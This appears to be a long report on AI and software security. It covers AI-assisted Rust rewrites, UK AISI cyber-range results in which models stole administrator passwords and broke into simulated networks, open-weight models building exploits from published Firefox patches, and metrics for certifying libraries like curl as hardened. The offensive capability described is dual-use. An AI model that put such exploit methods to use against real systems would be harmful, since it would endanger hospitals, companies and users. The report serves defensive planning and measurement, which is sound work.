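| 5,000 | 16 | $22 million | $53 million |

Review costs more than AI unless engineers read more than about 3,600 lines a day, which is seven or eight lines a minute without a break. Halving the price of AI would save $15 million, while a drop in reading speed from 1,000 lines a day to 500 would add $112 million.

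The share of the code that people read matters just as much. At 1,000 lines a day, checking one line in ten would cost $11 million, and AI would again be the larger expense. The price of a mass rewrite therefore depends largely on the quality of the automatic checks, because better checks let people read less. Cheaper models would lower the price much less, unless they also made those checks more reliable.

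None of these totals includes getting the new code into use, which took Canonical longer than any of the AI translations took to write.

### What attackers' AI could do by December 2026

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that two OpenAI models had completed its hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) contrasts this with a result from April, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier range, modelled on a small, weakly defended company. AISI found that Mythos Preview completed that 32-step attack, which would take a person about 20 hours, in three of ten attempts.

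The new range, Zero Energy, took five months to build. It has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to steal the administrator's scrambled password for the research department's Windows computers. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it finished. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

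The median cost and time are also falling quickly, from $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra to $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

Zorz also lists conditions that made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections for stored passwords. Nobody was watching for intruders, and the computers lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

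This is indirect evidence about hardening. Breaking into a network depends on settings and passwords as well as flaws in code, so the test doesn't show how quickly the models would find flaws in a library such as curl. But the models studied protocols and how the operating system works, tested their own hypotheses and built tools, and an attacker needs the same skills to exploit a library.

In June, the research group Epoch AI looked separately at finding flaws and writing exploits for them in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months. The gain in finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 large organisations published 262% more high- and critical-severity flaws than their 2025 average,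 but companies had also begun to spend far more on searching for them.

If the cost of exploiting flaws has fallen faster than the cost of finding them, attackers gain most from known flaws that owners have not yet repaired. The attacks so far fit this pattern. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Earlier in November, the agency's chief said that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, but experts had not then seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*).

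In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) says that the cyber risks of AI began to materialise in October, with a rush of disclosures of critical flaws, including some in PHP and the code-hosting service GitLab. Lambert expects the number of discoveries to level off, but only after a long time.

### How long the head start lasts

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview so that defenders could use it first, and OpenAI took a similar approach in August. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed Astra after the model reached critical hacking abilities in testing, and gave vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

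This works only until attackers can get something as good. Their most dependable way to do so is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a company being able to refuse their requests. In October the best open-weight model at cyber tasks was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI put the gap for the previous version, GLM-5.2, at four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open models.

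If the head start lasted six to seven months from the start of Glasswing on 7 April, it would have ended in October or early November 2026. That may be too early, because Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. If open models follow the trend without a similar jump, they will match Mythos Preview around May or June 2027. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so if open models are again six to seven months behind, one will be able to do what Astra did to Zero Energy at roughly the same time.

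Attackers may not have to wait that long, since the NCSC says some of them get access to commercial models through illegal resellers. Price is not much of an obstacle either. The Decoder reports that a long run on AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Four to seven months can be compared with how long defenders have taken.

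| Work | Time |
|---|---|
| Patching a serious flaw from Anthropic's scan, average in May 2026 | 2 weeks |
| Preparing the repair of PHP's critical flaw | 2 months |
| Rewriting Bun and putting it into Claude Code | About 6 weeks |
| Rewriting the Copilot runtime | 14.5 weeks |
| Installing a critical update on hospital equipment, US average | 16 months |
| Moving all of Ubuntu's core utilities to Rust | 19 months |
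| Great Refactor, if it opened in January 2027 | 3 years |

The two-week average understates how long maintainers take to fix flaws. When Anthropic published it, maintainers had not yet patched most of the serious flaws reported to them, so the average excluded the slow repairs.

The head start is long enough to write most repairs, and even to rewrite a program that has good tests, but it is far too short for equipment that people update slowly. A hospital that received a patch on the day Glasswing began and took the average 491 days to install it would finish in August 2027. Restricted access therefore protects hospitals much less than it protects organisations such as Google and Cloudflare, which can change their own systems in days.

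AI may not speed up installation as much as it speeds up attacks. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). If an AI agent makes a mistake, an attacker can usually try again, but a hospital may lose a working monitor.

### Whether 2030 is too late

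In August 2025, IFP set the deadline for the Great Refactor, before any model had completed either of AISI's ranges. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said of AI's effect on cyber operations, "The timeline is not years, it is months". NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in Britain within two years, or by about November 2028.

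Hospitals that take 491 days to install an update would need the new code by July 2027 to be ready for that date. If the Great Refactor started in January 2027 and worked at a steady pace until the end of 2029, it would have translated about 17 million lines, a sixth of the total, by July 2027. The last libraries would reach those hospitals around May 2031.

Attackers' models will also keep improving during the project. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have already exceeded that pace. Even at the February rate, the length would grow about 200-fold over the project's three years. Extrapolating that far is unreliable, but a plan that works only if attackers don't improve before 2030 is a bad one.

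The case for going ahead anyway is that the harm won't all happen at once. A library in use in 2035 will still need protection then, and Rust's protection against memory errors doesn't weaken as attackers' models improve. Late benefits could also be enough to justify the cost. The project would break even if it achieved 5% of the nearly $2 billion in savings that IFP estimates. On the much lower estimate of $320 million, based on curl, it would need to achieve 31%, which is possible but far less certain if the project comes after the worst attacks.

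There is also some evidence that careful work leaves less for stronger models to find. curl's developers had already searched its code with several AI scanners before Glasswing, and Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview then found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. But this result may not generalise, because Firefox's developers also test their code heavily and still found many flaws with Mythos Preview. Anthropic says they found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as they had found with an earlier Claude model two Firefox versions before.

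Models also still fail against some real targets. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, with challenges in four grades. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the Hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top grade. That supports spending on defence now, although the jump in the Hard grade suggests that models may soon solve top-grade challenges too.

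So 2030 is too late for the Great Refactor to be the main defence against the attacks the NCSC expects. Patches, and mitigation for equipment that can't be patched, have to come first. The rewrite is better justified as a way to stop paying for repeated vulnerability searches in libraries that will still be running in the 2030s. This is also a reason to finish the most dangerous libraries in the first year, even if the number of lines rewritten by then is disappointing.

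### When a patch tells attackers where to look

Repairing code faster has a cost of its own, because a patch shows where the flaw was. Suppose the developers of the earlier password check publish this repair:

```c
if (strlen(input) > 7) return;
```

Anyone who reads the new line learns that the old version mishandles input longer than seven letters. Turning a patch into an exploit used to take a skilled person. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could do it for Firefox, whose security fixes appear in public code before users receive the update. The model built working exploits for six releases, for about $1,000 apiece. Each exploit needed only one click from the victim.

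Firefox is a hard target, so many libraries may be cheaper to attack. At the same price per patch, trying all 629 patches from Anthropic's scan would cost an attacker about $630,000, though many of those flaws would not lead to a useful exploit. Firefox's developers can shorten the gap by releasing updates sooner after a fix becomes public, but the maker of a bedside monitor can do little to shorten a gap of 491 days.

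A rewrite reveals less than a patch does about where the old code's flaws are, because it changes every line. But attackers can run the old C version and the new Rust version on the same inputs, as Google did with giflib. An input that makes only the Rust version stop with an error may reveal a flaw in the C version, which most products will still use.

In its first months, a published patch can do more harm than good if attackers were unlikely to find the flaw without it. Suppose they had a 20% chance of finding it. If the developers keep quiet, each user faces that 20% risk. If the developers publish and attackers build an exploit from the patch, everyone who hasn't updated is exposed, so publishing reduces the total risk only if more than 80% of users update in time. Browser updates can often reach that many users in time, but hospital equipment can't be updated that quickly.

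AI changes this calculation by making flaws easier to find. If the chance that attackers find the flaw themselves rises to 90%, publication helps once more than 10% of users update in time. Keeping quiet also leaves every user exposed for as long as the flaw exists. The patch gap is therefore a strong reason to install updates faster and does little to justify repairing less code.

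## How to tell when a codebase counts as hardened

Every patch gives attackers a clue about the flaw it fixes, and every search for flaws costs money, so the people who run a hardening programme need a way to decide when a library has had enough work. "Hardened" only means harder to exploit than before, which one good repair can achieve. A claim that a library is hardened is useful when it is detailed enough for someone else to test.

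### What a usable claim includes

Whether curl was safe in August 2026 depended on its version, how it was built and what the attacker could do. The worst curl flaw of that year was a use-after-free in the code for uploads over HTTP/2, a version of the web's main protocol that carries several transfers on one connection. According to The Hacker News' *curl Patches HTTP/2 Upload Flaw After PoC Demonstrates Client-Side Code Execution* (2026), it affected versions 8.12.0 to 8.22.0. Debian 12 has an older version, so it never had the flaw, and copies of curl built without HTTP/2 could not reach the faulty code. An attacker also needed to control a server with a valid certificate and have the victim upload a file of about 135 KB to it.

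A usable claim that a codebase is hardened gives the version and build, the attacker's access and budget, the kinds of flaw covered and the date. A claim about libcurl, the part of curl that other programs build in, might read: "On 1 December 2026, an attacker who controlled a server and spent up to $10,000 on AI could not run code on a computer through libcurl 8.23.0, built with HTTP/2 for 64-bit Linux."

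A claim that a codebase is hardened needs to specify the attacker's budget, because hardly any large library would withstand an attacker with unlimited money. It also needs a date, because attacks get cheaper. On the UK's hardest simulated network, the median cost of a successful attack fell by 61% from one OpenAI model to the next.

The kinds of flaw matter just as much. *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* reports that curl's maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November. Only 14 were mistakes that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented, so curl could have had no memory errors and still had the other 67 vulnerabilities.

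### Counts that can rise while security stays the same

The number of lines translated is the easiest measure to report. In one of the AI-made Rust versions of curl, 185,000 lines of C became 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks. During that time, curl's maintainers fixed about 200 bugs and a few vulnerabilities, and the Rust version has none of those fixes. A programme that counted lines would still record 185,000 as hardened, even if nobody installed the Rust version.

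The number of flaws fixed depends on how hard people look for them and doesn't include the new ones programmers add. If programmers add ten flaws to a project each month and fix eight, after a year they will have fixed 96, but the code will have 24 more than when they started. A large total can also include only a few fixes per project. In September, Garrity found 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public record across 113 projects, an average of fewer than two each.

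CVE counts change with the rules for assigning them. Firefox 150 fixed 316 flaws that Mozilla had found internally, and Mozilla published them under three CVEs. It now gives each such flaw its own CVE, so the same work would produce 316. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn against judging security by CVE counts alone, since companies don't have to assign CVEs to flaws they discover themselves. curl's count has also changed for administrative reasons. Its maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, as Stenberg explains, and they have since raised the threshold for a Low-severity vulnerability.

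Scores for good practice have a similar weakness. In Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*, curl gets 9.0 out of 10 from an automated scorecard for open-source projects, up from 6.2 four years earlier. Curl had published 24 CVEs that week. Good habits probably make software safer, but the score doesn't estimate how many flaws are left.

### What a fuzzer has left to find

A fuzzer that finds nothing for a week may have run out of flaws, or it may be trying the same few things over and over. Marcel Böhme, a software-testing researcher, tells these apart with an estimate that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed, and that ecologists use to judge how many species they have yet to see. Böhme treats each input as an animal and the behaviour it triggers, such as a path through the program, as its species. The Good-Turing estimate is:

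chance that the next input shows something new ≈ behaviours seen exactly once ÷ inputs tried

This is because any input the fuzzer has already tried, had it come last, would have shown something new only if no other input had triggered the same behaviour. The share of such inputs is therefore the number of behaviours that only one input triggered, divided by the total number of inputs, and the next input should have about the same chance of showing something new.

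Suppose a fuzzer has tried 10 million inputs and seen 50 behaviours exactly once. The chance that the next input triggers a new behaviour is 50 in 10 million, or 1 in 200,000. At 1,000 inputs a second, the fuzzer would see a new behaviour about every 200 seconds. If the chance were 1 in 100 million, it would see one about every 28 hours.

Most new behaviours are harmless, so the chance of finding a new flaw is normally much lower than the chance of finding a new behaviour. The estimate only covers the kind of inputs this fuzzer generates. It also assumes that the fuzzer keeps generating them in the same way, but many fuzzers adjust their inputs based on earlier results.

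An attacker can design an input that a fuzzer would almost never produce. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a web page with a table of more than 65,535 rows, which overflowed a 16-bit row count. Fuzzers had missed this bug for years. Google's fuzzers have also found little in curl for years, but people using AI tools found dozens of vulnerabilities there in 2026. A low Good-Turing estimate for a fuzzer is therefore a reason to stop running it and try another method.

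### Comparing two searches

Ecologists estimate fish populations by catching some fish, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. This method, capture-recapture, can also be used to estimate the number of flaws in a library if two teams search the same version independently.

Suppose the first team finds 40 flaws and the second finds 30, with 24 in common. The second team has found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the flaws, its 30 are 60% of the total:

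40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different flaws, so an estimated four remain unfound.

This figure can be far too low if the two AI models are similar. Suppose the library really has 100 flaws, and 50 of them are of a kind neither model recognises. Among the other 50, the models find 40 and 30, with 24 in common. The formula still estimates 50 flaws in total, which implies that only 4 remain to be found, when in fact 54 do. Models trained on much the same code and past CVEs may well share such blind spots. Pairing an AI search with human specialists, or with a tool that works differently, should give a better estimate.

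The estimate can also be too high, because the overlap shrinks if the teams concentrate on different parts of the code or describe the same flaw so differently that nobody matches the two reports.

The searches also have to use the same version of the code. curl's maintainers repair flaws after each scan, so a later scan of the new code can't find them again, and curl's many published scans can't be used in the formula. To get an estimate, a programme would have to keep the first team's list private or give the second team the old code.

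### What an 86% detection rate means

In DARPA's contest, the finalists together found 54 of the 63 flaws (86%) that the organisers had planted. This is good evidence that they would find most flaws of the same kinds in similar projects. With only 63 flaws in the sample, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 92%. The rate also varied between projects, and every team missed two of the flaws in curl.

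Real flaws in an old library are probably harder to find than planted ones, because they are the ones that earlier searches missed. The finalists found 18 real flaws. If they had found 86% of the real flaws, as they did with the planted ones, the total would be about 21 and only three would remain. The actual number remaining is probably higher.

A tool's detection rate can fall sharply after one round of fixes even if the tool is exactly as good as before. Suppose a library has 90 easy flaws, each of which a search has a 95% chance of finding, and ten hard ones, each of which it has a 5% chance of finding. On average, the search finds 86% of the flaws and leaves 14, of which nine or ten are hard. If the maintainers fix everything it found and run an equally good search, the second search finds only about five of the 14, a detection rate of 34%.

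Planted flaws are better at exposing a weak search than at certifying a strong one. If a team misses half of them, its failure to find real flaws is weak evidence that the code has none. This check would have been useful for the May 2026 scan of curl with Claude Mythos Preview. The scan's report listed HTTP/2 among the areas covered and counted no memory-safety vulnerabilities. Later advisories describe three use-after-free flaws in HTTP/2 code that predates the scan: the serious one in uploads, *CVE-2026-18924*, and *CVE-2026-10536*. Planting a few use-after-free flaws might have shown that the scan could miss them in areas it listed as covered.

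### Unsafe code and proof coverage

In a Rust library, the share of `unsafe` code roughly indicates how much a reviewer has to check for memory errors. But 1% of a 100,000-line library is still 1,000 lines, and a mistake in one of them can corrupt memory that safe code uses. The number of `unsafe` blocks that an independent reviewer has approved is more informative than the percentage. The count should also cover any C libraries that the Rust code calls, because leaving them out can make a program look safer than it is. Most of curl's 2026 vulnerabilities could have occurred even in a library with no `unsafe` code.

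A claim of proof coverage should specify which functions are covered and which properties have been proved about them. The proof about Claude's Lean version of zlib, for example, did not cover the code for opening ZIP archives, which a 156-byte file could crash. Saying "the compression code is verified" would have been true but would not have ruled out that crash. It is more useful to list each function that accepts outside data and state whether someone has proved that no input can make it crash or leak memory contents. The list should also include what the proof assumes to be correct, such as the compiler.

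### The price of an exploit

A count of repaired flaws leaves out defences that make a flaw hard to use without removing it. Mozilla rates many Firefox flaws as high severity based on how the browser crashes, without building an exploit. One such flaw is usually not enough to take over the browser, because pages run inside a sandbox and the attacker needs a second flaw to get out. When Mozilla's engineers read the logs of their AI searches, they saw many attempts to escape through a weakness in shared JavaScript objects. Those attempts failed because the engineers had already locked the objects after years of reports.

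The cost of producing a working exploit reflects such defences. Testers give a current AI model the source code and past patches, set a budget and let it try repeatedly. If it succeeds, they divide the total spending by the number of exploits it produced.

If every attempt fails, testers can still estimate the minimum cost of a successful attack. Suppose 30 separate attempts at $1,000 each all fail. If the chance of success were 10% per attempt, 30 failures in a row would happen only 4% of the time, so the true chance is probably lower. An attacker would then need at least ten attempts on average, or $10,000. Testers therefore have to spend about three times the minimum they want to establish. To show that an attack costs at least $1 million, they would have to spend about $3 million, so this measure is practical for testing resistance to ordinary criminals but not to wealthy governments.

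The estimate applies only to attackers using that model in much the same way. Someone with a better model or a skilled human assistant may pay less. It also applies only to the version tested. The $1,000 exploits that Lee obtained from Firefox's patches, for example, threaten only people who haven't installed those patches.

### Firefox after the 271 flaws

Scanning the same code repeatedly is a more direct test. If a codebase is running out of flaws, each scan should find fewer than the last, even if it uses a stronger model.

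Firefox doesn't yet show this. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes Mozilla's account of the first two rounds. Work with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, and Mythos Preview then found the 271 flaws fixed in Firefox 150. Between the two rounds, Mozilla also improved the software that directs the models, so the change of model doesn't account for the whole increase.

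In April 2026 Mozilla released 423 security fixes, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. It wrote in May that it hadn't "bottomed on all the latent bugs". Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reports that Firefox 159, released on 27 October, still fixed 167 vulnerabilities six months after Firefox 150.

| | Firefox 150, found by Mythos Preview | Firefox 159, all sources |
|---|---|---|
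| High severity | 180 | 108 |
| Moderate | 80 | 52 |
| Low | 11 | 7 |
| Total | 271 | 167 |
| Share rated high | 66% | 65% |

The total is lower, but Mozilla has released new versions more often since September, so each one contains less work. If a new version now appears every two weeks, 167 fixes per version would come to about 360 a month, not far below April's 423. The share of flaws rated high severity has hardly changed.

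These figures don't prove that the repairs were wasted. Some of the flaws in Firefox 159 may be in new code, and Mozilla may be searching code it had not reached in April. To tell whether fewer old flaws remain, outsiders would need to know when programmers introduced each one.

### curl after two empty lists

curl looked much closer to running out. Before Mythos Preview, its developers had used several AI tools for eight to ten months, which led to 200–300 bug fixes. Stenberg describes the Mythos scan of 6 May on daniel.haxx.se. He had expected a long list but got five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team decided that three were behaviour that curl's documentation already described, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability of Low severity. The scan also found about 20 other bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos was much better than earlier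 tools, and called the excitement about it mainly marketing.

On 24 August Stenberg reported that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Within days AISLE, a security company, had sent curl 29 reports from its own AI system. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) says that six of them quickly became CVEs. AISLE sells this service, so it benefits from this result, but Stenberg had published the empty lists beforehand, and curl's maintainers decided which reports were valid. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) puts the company's total for one audit at 24 CVEs, apparently including those six.

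In *A UAF turned RCE*, Stenberg (2026) credits Luna Tong of Anthropic with later finding a flaw in curl's HTTP/2 uploads, using the company's new OSS Scanner. The flaw had been in every release since February 2025, so the May scan had missed it. It was curl's first High-severity flaw since 2023. Tong showed that a hostile server could use it to run code on the victim's machine, but only under conditions that Stenberg considers very unlikely in practice.

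OSS Scanner's first bulk report, which arrived on 5 November, listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers initially judged five to be vulnerabilities, all rated Low, and 36 to be ordinary bugs.

| Search in 2026 | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Highest severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, May | 5 | 1 | Low |
| Mythos and Codex Security, by 24 August | none left | – | – |
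| AISLE, from 24 August | 29 | 6 within days | Low |
| OSS Scanner, September | 1 | 1 | High |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 | Low |

So the yield falls when people rerun the same tool and can rise again when they switch to a different one. A stronger model may explain the rise, but AISLE credits the system around the model, and Anthropic hasn't told curl's team which model OSS Scanner uses. Publicity also affects the yield. AISLE (2026) says Stenberg's post about the May scan set off a flood of reports, and curl's next release had 18 CVEs, a record at the time.

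The confirmed total for 2026 is 0.46 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, nearly three times the rate implied by the thirty CVEs the curl project expected by the middle of the year. Only 0.08 per 1,000 lines are memory errors, so curl is a weaker candidate for a Rust rewrite than it appears from the total.

In April, Stenberg had proposed on daniel.haxx.se (2026) that progress be measured by the average age of newly discovered flaws. If tools can find nearly every flaw, they should soon find only recent ones, and the average should fall towards zero. It had not begun to fall then. Of the flaws found later, the one rated High was 19 months old, one of the HTTP/2 use-after-free flaws dated from 2015, and AISLE's June findings included the oldest that anyone had reported in curl. The average age is a better measure than a CVE count, but it can mislead at first because a good new tool raises it by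 finding old flaws.

Curl looks better when its flaws are judged by severity. It has published only three High-severity flaws since 2021, and many of the Low-severity ones need combinations of options that hardly anyone would use. The evidence suggests that serious flaws in curl are rare and hard to exploit, but it doesn't show that none are left.

### Counting the copies that people run

A repaired library protects only the systems that use the repaired version. If 99% of curl's estimated 30 billion installations receive a fix, 300 million still have the flaw.

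Owners may not be able to install the fix themselves. Stenberg describes a meeting with staff at a large US power company whose security scanner had found an old `libcurl.dll`, a file containing the library, in Windows' system folder. They wanted curl's team to update it, but another application had installed the file, and only that application's maker knew how to build a working replacement. The staff first had to find out which application it was. If a manufacturer instead builds libcurl directly into its program, there is no separate file to find.

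Version numbers can mislead in both directions. Debian 13 fixed the HTTP/2 flaw in a package still numbered 8.14.1, which looks vulnerable when compared with curl's list of affected versions. For another flaw, Debian's *CVE-2026-19931* shows a fixed package in the development branch while Debian 12 and 13 were still vulnerable.

Deployment therefore needs its own measure: the share of copies in a given product that contain the repair after a set number of days. A library could pass every technical test and still leave hospitals exposed for the 491 days they take on average to install a critical update. Certifying the library and the product separately makes sense because it would prevent the maker of a bedside monitor from citing curl's good results when the monitor contains an old copy.

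### An acceptance test for libcurl

A testing body could check the earlier claim about libcurl 8.23.0 by assuming an attacker who controls a server, has the source code and can spend $10,000 on AI. The claim covers any flaw that lets the server run code on the client or read the client's memory or passwords. It excludes crashes and flaws in other libraries.

| Test | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Known flaws | No unrepaired High or Critical flaw, and no Medium one older than 30 days |
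| Fuzzing | For every harness, a chance below 1 in 100 million that the next input shows a new behaviour |
| Planted flaws | Each search team finds at least 54 of 60, including 16 of the 20 modelled on flaws that earlier searches missed |
| Two independent searches | Neither finds a High or Critical flaw, and the overlap implies that they found at least 90% of all flaws |
| Exploit price | No working exploit in 30 attempts costing $1,000 each |
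| Maintenance | Named maintainers can release a repair for a High flaw within 30 days |
| Deployment, for each product | At least 90% of copies have the repair within 30 days of its release |

The two teams must use different models and methods. In the earlier example with 40 and 30 findings, they together found 46 of an estimated 50 flaws, or 92%, which would pass. If they find too few flaws to compare, the decision must rest on the planted flaws and the exploit attempts. A Rust version would also need an independent reviewer's approval of every `unsafe` block and a proof that no input can crash the code that reads messages from the server.

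The maintenance test exists because a library can lose its developers. The current maintainers of Mbed TLS, an encryption library that curl can use, will stop working on it in April 2027. If nobody replaces them, even excellent test results will soon be of little use.

One round of testing would cost about $55,000 per library: $30,000 for the exploit attempts, $8,600 for two searches at Team Atlanta's average cost per project, and about $16,000 for four weeks of an engineer's time to plant flaws and check reports. Testing 570 libraries four times a year would cost $124 million annually, more than the Great Refactor's five-year budget. Testing only the 50 most dangerous libraries would cost $11 million a year and is a reasonable place to start.

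If libcurl passed on 1 December 2026, the label would lapse on 1 March 2027 unless libcurl passed again. Three months is about half the time open-weight models have recently taken to catch up with the best closed ones. A new release could carry the label only after a search of the changed code. If a clearly stronger AI model came out, the searches and exploit attempts would have to be repeated within two weeks.

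Any of these results would revoke the label at once:

- The maintainers confirm a High or Critical flaw that the claim covers.
- Somebody produces a working exploit for less than $10,000.
- Searchers find two Medium flaws within the three months.
- The project loses the maintainers who promised repairs.

To regain the label, the maintainers would have to repair the flaw, search for similar mistakes nearby and pass the whole test again. That search is urgent because, as Stenberg (2026) observes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, many researchers now run AI on every published fix to look for similar mistakes. The maintainers would not lose the label over low-severity flaws. Few of these would ever harm a user, and if they counted, curl could rarely keep the label for a month.

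curl's own history shows how the rules would work. Suppose version 8.22.0 had received the label on its release on 2 September, when two AI tools had recently found nothing more. The High-severity report of 15 September would have ended it after 13 days. The repair came out 29 days after the report, just inside the limit, and the five Low flaws from November's scan would not have cost version 8.23.0 its label.
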